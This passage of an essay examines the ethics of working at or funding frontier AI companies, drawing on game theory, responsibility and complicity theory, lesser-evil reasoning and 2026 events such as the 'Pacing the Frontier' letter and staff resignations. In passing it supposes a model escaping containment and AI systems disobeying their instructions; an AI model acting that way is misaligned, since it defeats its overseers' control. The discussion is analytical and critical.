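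For a company, the result would be an agreement that stops the race. If the agreement could still fail for lack of support, a company that supports it is helping, even if nobody can identify whose support was decisive. But if some rival is certain to race regardless, and that rival alone could cause a catastrophe, restraint by the others can't prevent the catastrophe in this way, though it might delay it. Nefsky's account and Carlsmith's argument therefore both depend on whether joint restraint is still possible.

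### Whether joint restraint is available

At the end of July 2026, employees of several frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces its text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatories. Fudenberg and Koh report more than 1,300 by late September. The signatories describe each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They ask the US government to support work with other countries on tools for controlling the speed of development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

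This is evidence that many people inside the companies see something like a stag hunt. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that because nobody is willing to stop alone, "to survive we must coordinate to slow down." But the letter doesn't ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An AI policy expert told Nolan that many signatories don't want a pause, only the option of one.

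The signatories were also a minority. A count on the first day found 546 at Anthropic, about 10% of its staff, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind division. Senior people were overrepresented, so the letter is better evidence of the companies' leaders' views than those percentages suggest. But a company gives up much less by signing a request for tools than by using them. Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter "softpedaling". He pointed out that some experts put the chance that AI will destroy civilisation at 2–20%, and others at 90% or more. If experts disagreed similarly about a bridge's safety, he argued, somebody would close it immediately.

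In early September, the state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws urged the companies to work together on pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September, after Amodei's essay appeared, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in agreeing with Amodei. Whatever their motives, it is now harder for any of the four to claim that the other three are certain to race regardless.

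The statements don't prove that the companies would keep an agreement. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, warned of a long history of technology companies saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he cited as an example OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

An agreement might also be illegal. Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had broken antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, only to the companies deciding together, which they say would give subscribers less for their money.

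If the plaintiffs are right, the law lets each company slow down alone, which each says it can't do, but forbids them from agreeing to slow down together, which might solve the problem. The plaintiffs have some reason to worry, because an agreement among the leading companies could also protect those companies' profits from newer competitors. Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. Altman thought OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both can be right, because a company can improve its safety alone but may need legal protection to agree with its rivals on how fast to develop AI.

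**The United States and China.** In January, Amodei wrote that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he didn't see how anyone could persuade them not to. One reader replied online that whether countries could cooperate seemed as hard to predict as whether alignment would succeed. By September, Amodei was proposing to seek international agreements. He thought the most feasible was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

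Trump's objection that slowing down would help China was already familiar in his administration. A few days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic". A country might understandably distrust an offer to slow down from a rival that is ahead and restricts its access to chips.

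After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but were unlikely to cooperate substantially any time soon because of the competition between them.

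The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports just before the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these reported agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. They may still be useful in a stag hunt, where each side needs a way to learn what the other is doing, but they give far less assurance than either would need to stop.

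Joint restraint therefore looks more achievable among the leading American companies than between the two countries. A company can test whether its rivals would race regardless by offering to keep to a stated limit for as long as they do, with outside inspectors checking everyone. If the others accept and the inspections work, all of them avoid the race. If they refuse, the company has lost very little, because it never stopped alone, and it has much better evidence for its claim that the others won't stop.

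## Dividing responsibility among companies, executives and employees

Game theory treats a company as one player, much as the trolley problem puts one person at the switch. But a frontier AI company has directors who approve its budget, managers who set its schedule, engineers who train its models and researchers who test them. Investors pay for the work, customers make it profitable, and regulators may decline to stop it. If the company causes a catastrophe, each of these people can blame the others.

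In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to a government's policy that it can be hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for it. He called this the problem of many hands. He thought the usual answers, blaming only whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility. In a company, the first would excuse an engineer who knowingly disabled a safety check, and the second would blame a receptionist as much as the chief executive. Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, holding them responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do was one of its causes and they weren't acting in ignorance or under compulsion.

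Few senior people at an AI company could excuse themselves by claiming that they didn't know the risks or had no other options. Many of them say publicly that AI could kill everyone, and they could easily find other work. A junior employee whose visa depends on the job has a better case for claiming a lack of options.

### Responsibility voids

Sometimes several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility void. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that other philosophers have been "too quick" to conclude that voids exist. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome under three conditions:

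- The person is an agent, able to understand and act on reasons.
- The person's act was a cause of the outcome, by Wright's test of a necessary part of a sufficient set.
- The person had a reasonable opportunity to do something less likely to contribute to the outcome.

A responsibility void can arise only if everyone involved fails at least one condition for being responsible. Suppose a model escapes because two security teams each made a sensible change on the same night, and neither could have known about the other's. Both teams contributed to the escape, but neither had a reasonable opportunity to avoid doing so. If a manager should have made the teams tell each other about their changes, the manager is responsible and there is no void.

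The third condition requires that a person could have avoided *contributing* to the outcome, not that they could have prevented it. An engineer who could have worked elsewhere meets this condition even if the company would have filled the job the next day, so replaceability doesn't create a responsibility void.

Responsibility can also be fragmented, with different people responsible for different features of an outcome. A safety team might be responsible for missing a flaw and a sales team for rushing the release, while nobody is responsible for the whole disaster. *Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2017) shows that for a large class of situations, a decision procedure without a dictator can rule out responsibility voids only by allowing fragmentation. Anyone who wants an AI company to have both one clearly accountable person and real checks on that person may therefore have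 to compromise.

OpenAI faced this choice when it drafted its rules for dangerous models. Saunders, who worked there for three years, recalls that the chief executive remained the main person deciding whether a system was safe enough to release. A Safety Advisory Group could advise the chief executive, who could overrule it. This arrangement would make it fairly clear who was responsible for a reckless release, but hard for anyone else to prevent one.

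### When a board's votes don't add up

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book Group Agency that some organisations are agents in their own right. A group agent forms and acts on judgments that can differ from those of its members. Their argument starts from a puzzle about voting.

Suppose three directors must decide whether their company should continue building frontier AI. They all agree that it should continue if both rivals will build it anyway and the company is safer than its rivals, and that otherwise it should stop.

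| | Rivals will build anyway | We are safer | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes, 2–1** | **Yes, 2–1** | **No, 2–1** |

Although each director's views are consistent, the majority accepts both reasons for continuing and then votes to stop. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) gives examples of the same pattern among jurors, university tenure committees, and employees voting on a pay cut.

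List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can give consistent answers for every possible set of votes if it counts everyone's vote equally and settles each linked question by the same rule, looking only at the votes on that question. To be consistent, the board has to let its answer to at least one question differ from its members' views on that question.

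If the directors vote on each of the two claims and accept the conclusion that follows, the company continues, although two of the three think it should stop. If they vote only on whether to continue, it stops, although a majority rejects each possible reason for stopping. Whoever chooses the questions therefore decides what the company does.

The argument for continuing had five premises. If each of five directors rejects a different premise, every premise passes 4–1. A board that voted on each premise separately would therefore keep building, even though no director accepted the argument.

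List and Pettit conclude that a company's judgment isn't simply a tally of its members' judgments. They also think a well-organised company can recognise moral reasons and control what it does, so we can hold it responsible as we would a person. Pettit argued that otherwise no one would answer for some wrongs. After a vote on the two claims, Director B can say "I never thought we were safer" and Director C can say "I never thought our rivals would go ahead". As Da Silva notes, voters in such cases can point to their own consistent votes to suggest they aren't responsible for the result.

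However, Director B could have stopped the company by voting against the claim about rivals, which would then have lost 2–1. B would have had to vote against a sincere belief, so there is a responsibility void only if we think a director may never do that. Braham and van Hees made this objection in 2011, and it seems right when so much is at stake. B could also have told the others that most directors thought the company should stop, and asked for a vote on stopping.

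Holding the company responsible doesn't excuse its members. List and Pettit thought people could still be responsible for designing a bad procedure, for failing to object to it, or for what they did in the company's name. Their argument for group agents is most useful when a harm is larger than the faults of the individuals who contributed to it, but it is a poor defence for directors who knew what their votes would lead to.

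### Complicity

Most people at an AI company never vote on whether it should continue, but their work helps it continue. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz examined this kind of involvement in his 2000 book Complicity, using the example of the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. More than a thousand bombers took part, and the raids and the firestorm they started killed about 25,000 people. The city would still have burned if any one crew had not flown. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, hardly any of the airmen were responsible for what happened.

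Kutz thought this was the wrong test. He held that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference their own part makes. An airman who means to do his part in a raid is accountable for the fire it causes, even if he doesn't want the city to burn. Kutz also held that accountability depends on who is holding the person to account. A survivor of the fire may demand things of the airman that another member of his crew may not.

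Kutz's account explains why staff can't escape blame by saying that the company would have trained the model without them. But on his account, they are to blame only if they take part in a wrong. If the company's work makes everyone safer and is morally permissible, its engineers share responsibility for something good.

The physician Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin offered a way to grade complicity in On Complicity and Compromise (2013). They consider how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for helping, how much the help contributes, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Responsibility for helping depends on whether people acted voluntarily and what they knew, or should have known. The size of the contribution depends on such things as how essential it was, how close it was to the wrong, and whether anyone could undo it. Their rough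 formula is:

blame = (badness × responsibility × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Someone who was forced to help, or could not have known what the help was for, scores zero because responsibility is a factor in both terms of the formula. Someone who knowingly shares a bad purpose scores above zero even if they contributed very little.

Blame in this sense is only one consideration, and Lepora and Goodin think it can be right to be complicit. One of their cases is the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. People who had organised the killings controlled the camps and diverted some of the aid. Staying strengthened the killers, but leaving meant abandoning sick people who had done nothing wrong. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity where Lepora later worked, split over whether to stay. Its French section left in late 1994, while others stayed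 longer.

The table applies both accounts to three people at or around a frontier company, on the assumption that the company's work is wrong because it adds too much risk.

| | Taking part (Kutz) | Contribution (Lepora and Goodin) | Shared purpose (Lepora and Goodin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities engineer | Yes, in making the model more powerful | Direct, and hard to undo once rivals copy it | Wants more capable AI, but not a catastrophe |
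| Safety researcher | Yes, if the job is to get models ready for release | May add to the danger or reduce it | Wants less dangerous AI |
| Investor | Yes, by paying for the work | Large for an early backer, tiny for most later shareholders | Usually wants profit |

**The capabilities engineer** makes the most direct contribution and can least easily claim ignorance. In an online forum, someone working on capabilities at Anthropic defended the job as reducing the overall risk of extinction, but saw about a 25% chance that it was a horrible mistake. The same person thought that most staff at AI companies had ordinary morals rather than evil ones. Another participant replied that good intentions aren't enough, and that people who work hard for a company that turns out to be a scam bear some responsibility for helping its victims, even if they didn't know. An engineer who sees a 25% chance of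 doing immense harm knows about the danger, and so has to argue that the risk is worth taking.

**The safety researcher** is harder to judge, because people can describe the same job as helping to build a frontier model or as trying to stop it from killing anyone. Kutz's account gives us no way to choose between these descriptions. Lepora and Goodin's works better because it is based on what the work contributes. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may prevent harm, while one whose main achievement is to reassure customers may help the company develop models faster. Like the doctors in the camps, the same researcher may do both.

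**Investors'** responsibility varies most. Someone who funded a company when few others would may have made it possible, but buying shares from another shareholder on the stock market gives the company no money. Responsibility also depends on what investors knew. Carlsmith thinks some evidence suggests that early investors in Anthropic believed it wouldn't push the frontier. If so, they are less responsible for that investment than for any they made after learning otherwise.

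Large shareholders may also have votes. A commenter on Carlsmith's post understood that, as of November 2024, a trust controlled three of the five seats on Anthropic's board, but that a large enough majority of voting shareholders could change the trust. A shareholder with enough votes to protect or remove a cautious board bears more responsibility than a small saver whose pension fund owns a few shares.

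### Whether responsibility shrinks when people share it

If directors, engineers, investors and millions of customers are all responsible, it may seem that nobody in particular is. Some psychological research supports this worry. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, participants heard someone apparently having a seizure in another room. Before the voice cut out, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

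The experiment shows that people act as if sharing responsibility reduces it, but not that they are right. Blame need not be divided among the people who share it. If two people hold a man down while a third stabs him, each can be guilty of murder, and adding a fourth person doesn't reduce each person's guilt from a third to a quarter. By contrast, four people can split the cost of damage equally, each paying a quarter, though courts often let the victim collect the whole sum from any one of them.

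People at the same company may still differ in how much they are to blame. A chief executive can stop a training run, while a new engineer can only object to it or refuse to help. Marks, the Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." This is one insider's impression, but if it is right, the people with the most power are also the least able to say they didn't know about the risks.

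The objection is stronger as a practical warning, because a duty that belongs to everyone is easy to neglect, and employees may be unable to speak freely. While OpenAI was drafting its rules for dangerous models, Saunders and several colleagues argued that it should promise not to release the riskiest systems unless it could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI agreed. Many or all of the people who spoke up in that discussion have since left. Departing staff could lose vested shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. OpenAI took steps to withdraw those terms after they became public. Anthropic has also dropped secret agreements that barred former staff from disparaging it. Such agreements make it harder for employees to act on their share of the responsibility.

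### Rotblat leaves the Manhattan Project

Saunders used to imagine that he had been a physicist in the 1940s, had joined the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb, and had then watched the destruction of Hiroshima, knowing that he had "some small share of the responsibility." He hoped he would have resigned from the project, as Joseph Rotblat did.

Rotblat was a Polish physicist who moved to Liverpool in 1939. That year he realised that an atomic bomb might be possible, and the idea horrified him. He worked on it anyway, because he feared that Germany would build one first and thought that only the threat of retaliation would deter Hitler from using it. His wife was still in Warsaw when the war began, and she died in the Holocaust. In early 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos.

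Joseph Rotblat described leaving the Manhattan Project in a 1985 essay. He recalled that over dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its attempt to build a bomb. This removed his reason for being there, so he asked to leave. Security officers accused him of planning to take secrets to the Soviet Union, but he showed that their main evidence was false. They let him go on the condition that he not tell his colleagues why. He told his colleagues he was worried about his wife, and left on Christmas Eve.

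Rotblat had asked other scientists why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most were content to let somebody else decide how to use what they had made.

His departure made no difference by the but-for test. The project tested its bomb in July 1945, and the United States destroyed two Japanese cities in August. On Kutz's account, it still mattered that he stopped taking part, although he remained accountable for what he had already done. He went on to use physics in medicine and helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. In the essay, he admitted that he could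 not guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

Rotblat's reason for building the bomb was close to the argument for continuing AI development, and he left when it no longer applied. An AI researcher can't simply copy him, because the rival companies haven't given up, but can pay attention, as he did, to whether the race is still real. Saunders warns companies against racing their own shadow, and thinks people could possibly have known sooner that Germany was not close to a bomb. He wants anyone in such a race to write down the conditions under which they would stop. An AI company that stopped could have its staff make existing models more reliable instead of sending everyone home.

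### Carlsmith joins Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he led a team studying how AI might transform or endanger the world. In autumn 2025 he announced that he was leaving to join Anthropic in mid-November. In the same post, he gave a double-digit probability that the kind of AI companies like Anthropic are building would destroy "the entire future of the human species". He also thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing or helping to cause that outcome, and that everyone who works there should face this directly.

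He joined Anthropic mainly because he thought he might do more good there than anywhere else. The company wanted help designing Claude's character, a partly philosophical job for which he was unusually well qualified. He had also written about AI companies from the outside for years and wanted to see what it would take to put his ideas about alignment into practice.

Carlsmith himself raised a good objection to the job. A dangerous AI would probably be one that disobeyed its instructions, so better instructions might not help much. He gave this some weight, but replied that an AI could also do terrible damage by following badly written instructions, and that the line between obeying and disobeying isn't always clear.

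He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because the world looked worse to him when he imagined it without the company. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, partly because a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. But he didn't think this settled whether he should work there. He wrote that people who join a harmful institution usually add to what it already does, but that a particular job can work against it. Even then, he thought, one has to ask whether a moral rule forbids taking part. He felt intuitively that at least some of the people he knew in such jobs were right to do them, and he felt the same about some people at Anthropic, such as Hubinger.

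Carlsmith also took precautions. He and Anthropic agreed that he could write freely about AI as long as he spoke only for himself, and that he would need approval only for writing about his work there. If this failed in practice, he would treat it as a strong reason to leave. He planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave even if his shares lost their value. He also worried that so many people who care about AI safety already work at Anthropic, but he mostly just accepted this.

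One reader commented that Carlsmith's post reads as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic", yet reaches the opposite conclusion. The reader thought he should have considered working against such companies, for example by lobbying for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the arguments differently. Carlsmith did discuss working for restraint from outside, and answered that people inside a company can also promote it by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. But his case depends heavily on Anthropic being better than his own alternatives, and outsiders can't check that comparison because he chose not to explain it.

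By Lepora and Goodin's standards, Carlsmith would be highly responsible for his contribution if the company's work turned out to be wrong, because he joined voluntarily and had described the danger in detail beforehand. He also made it much easier for others to hold him to what he said.

### Coxon leaves Anthropic, and his colleagues reply

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Nolan, he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but felt locked in a race. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether.

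Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there vested. That is good evidence that he was sincere, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead.

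According to paddo, some critics say he spent only six weeks at Anthropic. On either figure, he had seen little of how the company makes decisions, so his colleagues' replies are important evidence. Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, replied within a few hours, "Jacob is correct here". In the same post, Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and said it was trying its best.

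Marks recommended Coxon's posts and wrote that AI developers continue despite the danger because they have commercial incentives and believe they are racing against less responsible developers. Marks added that many of their staff desperately want to slow down. Marks had chosen to do safety research at Anthropic, hoping to make extinction less likely.

Others at the AI companies joined in. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% higher chance of survival, and expected that many colleagues would too. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) asked whether they would do so once Anthropic's stock market listing brought in billions. When Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, warned in a personal capacity that there was no viable scientific plan for self-improving AI, Zeteo asked whether Wang bore some "personal" responsibility for the mess. The question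 is fair, but it would be a pity if it discouraged insiders from speaking. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies more shocking than the resignation.

Coxon, who left Anthropic, worked on making models more capable, while Hubinger and Marks, who stayed, study how to make them safer. Someone who thought Anthropic was taking unacceptable risks could consistently want Coxon to leave and the other two to stay, just as a doctor might treat patients in a camp but refuse to carry supplies for the men who ran it. Their choices therefore aren't necessarily opposite answers to the same question, although Stanciuc describes Coxon as deciding that the argument about rivals wasn't good enough to keep working under and Hubinger as deciding that it was.

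Employees who stayed also made the resignation more effective. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with about 6 million for a similar message from Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. paddo credits the difference to current employees, who replied to confirm what Coxon said. Coxon had also arranged press coverage in advance, so the replies may not explain all of it. Still, a warning from someone who has left is harder to dismiss when people still at the company confirm it.

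Employees who speak out still have to decide how long to stay. Saunders left OpenAI after concluding that it had ignored his proposals and that he could no longer trust its leaders. He thinks leaving is the safest default for people who can't uphold their own principles. Carlsmith hopes he would admit his mistake and leave if he came to think joining Anthropic was wrong. In their replies to Coxon, neither Hubinger nor Marks said what would make them leave.

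## Moral limits, consent and the authority to decide

Suppose every forecast in the argument for continuing is right, so a rival will build superintelligence anyway and a careful company lowers the chance of catastrophe by staying at the frontier. Premise 5 then permits the company to stay, because it allows choosing the less harmful of two available acts. But the same premise would permit the transplant surgeon to operate, so lowering the total harm can't be enough to justify an act. It may also matter how the company lowers the harm, whether the people at risk would agree, and whether the company has the authority to decide.

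### Jim and the captain

Bernard Williams published the case of Jim in 1973, alongside that of George the chemist. Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he walks into a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty randomly chosen captives to discourage protests. The captain offers Jim, as a foreign guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free, but if he refuses, one of the captain's men, Pedro, will kill all twenty. Jim can't overpower anyone, and the captives are begging him to accept.

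Utilitarians say that Jim should obviously shoot. Williams supposed they were right about what Jim should do, but he objected to "obviously". He thought it made a great difference whether Jim or Pedro does the killing, while on the utilitarian theory it makes no basic difference. If Jim refuses, Pedro kills the captives, and it would be misleading to say that Jim killed them by letting Pedro do it.

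In one respect, Jim's position is more like an AI company's than the bystander's is. The man Jim shoots would have died anyway, and the companies say that nobody is safe to begin with.

But Jim's situation differs from an AI company's. The captain has told Jim what will happen, while the company has to forecast it. AI companies race partly out of fear of one another, whereas the captain's reason for ordering the killings isn't a fear that Jim will do it first. Jim also has to act only once, and he knows what the captives want because they are telling him.

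### The conditions for choosing a lesser evil

Philosophers and lawyers call Jim's defence a lesser-evil justification. It permits an act that would normally wrong somebody, because the act prevents something much worse. A hiker caught in a blizzard, for example, may break into a stranger's cabin to stay alive. Versions differ, but they usually include most of the conditions in this table.

| Condition | Jim | A careful AI company |
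|---|---|---|
| The act prevents much more harm than it does | Saves nineteen people and kills one who would have died anyway | On the earlier invented figures, removes ten points of risk and adds five |
| The act is likely to work | Yes, if the captain keeps his word | Depends on its chance of being first and its influence on rivals |
| No less harmful act would work | Jim can't fight or bargain | A slower pace or a joint limit might |
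| The agent isn't to blame for the emergency | He has only just arrived | Some founders helped to start the race |

In the first row, staying in the race creates a 5% chance that the company's own system causes a catastrophe, but lowers the chance that a rival's does from 40% to 30%. The company therefore removes two units of risk for each one it imposes, while the bystander at the switch saves five people for each one he kills. Philosophers disagree about how large the ratio of harm prevented to harm caused has to be, but hardly anyone thinks it is enough to prevent slightly more harm than one causes.

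The third condition is the hardest for a company to meet. The company may be able to show that staying is better than quitting, but it must also show that no other option would do as well with less risk. That became harder in September 2026, when the leading American companies all endorsed a slower pace.

Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, people who helped cause an emergency can still plead that they chose the lesser evil. But someone who caused the emergency recklessly can't use that defence against a charge that requires only recklessness. The same limit applies to people who were reckless in judging that their act was necessary. By analogy, a company that had hardly looked into whether its rivals would stop couldn't rely on its belief that they wouldn't.

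Helen Frowe argued in a 2018 paper that anyone who has a lesser-evil justification normally has a duty to act on it, unless doing so would require too great a sacrifice from them. If she is right, a company that met every condition would usually be required, rather than merely permitted, to keep building.

### Where moral constraints come from

Someone who believes in moral constraints may think the company shouldn't be weighing these risks at all. In an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares working for an AI company to being a slightly less brutal camp guard and tries to work out where such constraints come from.

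Alexander starts with the rule against assassinating elected leaders, even very bad ones. An assassin who expects good results may be wrong. But even an assassin who is right should hold back, because far more people believe they can predict such results than actually can, and everyone is safer if none of them acts on that belief.

He then looks for a general rule. "Act as if everyone will follow your example" would require Ukraine to disband its army, since the world would be better if every country did. "Don't be the first to break a norm that generally works" lets Ukraine keep its army, but it would also let Alexander exaggerate a good charity's benefits on his blog, because plenty of bloggers already mislead their readers. He ends up combining the two into a rule against doing what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so badly that you would be cooperating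 while your enemy took advantage of you.

By this test, Alexander doesn't think people who support the least irresponsible AI companies are crossing a line. Many such companies already exist, with tens of thousands of employees, so he considers any norm against supporting them thoroughly broken. He admits that the same reasoning would justify taking the camp guard's job, which is a good reason to doubt it.

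The result also depends on how one describes the norm. "Don't support an AI company" has broken down, but nearly everybody on Earth still follows "Don't build something that you believe could kill everyone". Alexander's exception is for people whose enemies would exploit their restraint, so it fits a company whose rivals are determined to race. It fits less well if the rivals have offered to slow down too.

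*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* replies that a constraint of this kind applies only to people with certain beliefs. Nobody would object to supporting a company that used AI to help puppies. People object to supporting a frontier company because it might cause extreme harm, so on this view, a supporter violates the constraint only if they *believe* that it might. Critics who think a supporter has misjudged the danger should say so instead of accusing the supporter of violating a constraint.

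This implies that an engineer who has never taken the danger seriously breaks no rule, while Carlsmith, who publishes a double-digit probability that AI like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future, may well be breaking one. It would be odd if people could escape a moral constraint by thinking less about what they do. The reply compares smashing a host's glass on purpose, which breaks a rule, with dropping it by accident, which doesn't. But a guest who juggles the glasses without considering what might happen has also done something wrong.

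A commenter's deeper objection was that a moral rule is meant to override people's calculations, so it has to apply even to those who are convinced that following it would be a mistake this time. The commenter added that a rule should also bind people with different values, which matters here because people at AI companies don't necessarily agree on what a good outcome would be. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at these companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Someone who measured expected good that way, and considered nothing else, could see extinction as an acceptable sacrifice.

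The forum post *AI safety* used the Footbridge case to consider deliberately causing an AI disaster to frighten the world into regulation. Its author withdrew the argument four years later.

### Murder or surgery

In the forum exchange about Anthropic, a critic of the company and a defender of plans like Anthropic's disagreed about what kind of act building dangerous AI is. The critic compared it to murder. If several people are planning to murder Bob, the critic argued, you still may not murder him yourself, even by a method slightly less likely to succeed. The critic thought building a doomsday machine was far worse than murder, and that other people's plans to build one did not excuse it.

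The defender answered that if you don't murder someone, that person normally lives, whereas if one company stops, everyone may die anyway. The defender added that nobody at Anthropic intends to cause extinction, and suggested comparing the company to a surgeon who operates on a patient with a deadly disease, which adds a new risk of death but lowers the overall risk. The critic replied that a surgeon may not do this to people who haven't agreed to it, however good the odds.

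The surgeon is the better comparison if the company does lower the risk, because a patient may gain years of life from an operation, while Bob gains nothing from a second murderer. But the critic is right that the surgeon's permission comes from the patient. Doctors may operate without asking only if the patient can't answer and the operation can't wait. The public can answer, and the companies have had time to ask, since they have been discussing the danger for more than ten years.

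The defender pointed out that ordinary morality makes exceptions for consent, self-defence and innocent people who are forced to do terrible things. The defender proposed another exception, that people may risk causing a disaster if it could well happen anyway and they believe, after allowing for their own biases, that they are making it less likely. During the pandemic, for instance, some governments delayed second doses of vaccine so that as many people as possible could get a first. The defender thought this was clearly worth doing, even though it might have helped resistant strains to spread.

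The critic feared that the exception would excuse too much, because a general who declares that war is inevitable and asks only how to end it quickly will never accept responsibility for starting it. The critic also thought rules against lying or killing matter most when the stakes are high, because people are then most tempted to break them. The defender thought that rules developed for ordinary life might not apply, because humanity had never faced anything like a doomsday machine, and that only lowering the risk of extinction mattered.

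They disagree mainly about whether people can correct for their own biases. The defender's exception is reasonable if people can, but if they can't, those who use it will mostly be people who overestimate how much good they are doing. Having someone else check the estimate would help with this and make the exception much easier to accept.

### What the workmen would have agreed to

Some philosophers use consent to defend turning the trolley. Imagine that six workmen draw lots each morning, and five go to the main track and one to the side track. Before the draw, each has a five in six chance of dying in an accident if bystanders leave the switch alone, and a one in six chance if they turn the trolley. All six would therefore want bystanders to turn it. Thomson explored this idea in her 1990 book The Realm of Rights. The bystander could tell the man on the side track that, before the draw,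 he would have agreed to this himself.

The same reasoning also supports acts that most people reject. If six people knew that one of them would be healthy and five would need organs, but not who would be which, each would have a better chance of living under a policy of killing the healthy one for organs. In "The Survival Lottery" (1975), John Harris imagined a society in which a computer chooses healthy people at random to supply organs to the dying. Few readers would want to live there, although more people would survive.

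A second problem is that the workmen never agreed to anything. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The fact that people would have agreed to a policy can show that it is fair to them, but it can't give anyone the authority that their actual agreement would.

This argument requires people to imagine less when an AI company makes it than when the bystander does. Everyone would be at risk whichever option the company chose, so people can ask whether its gamble is good for them without pretending not to know which track they are on.

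### Whether everyone would accept the gamble

In *Contractualism and social risk*, the philosopher Johann Frick (2015) develops a test for questions like this. He starts from contractualism, the view that an act is right only if one could justify it to each person it affects. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, explains that contractualists want unanimous hypothetical agreement because it rules out simply adding up gains and losses across different people.

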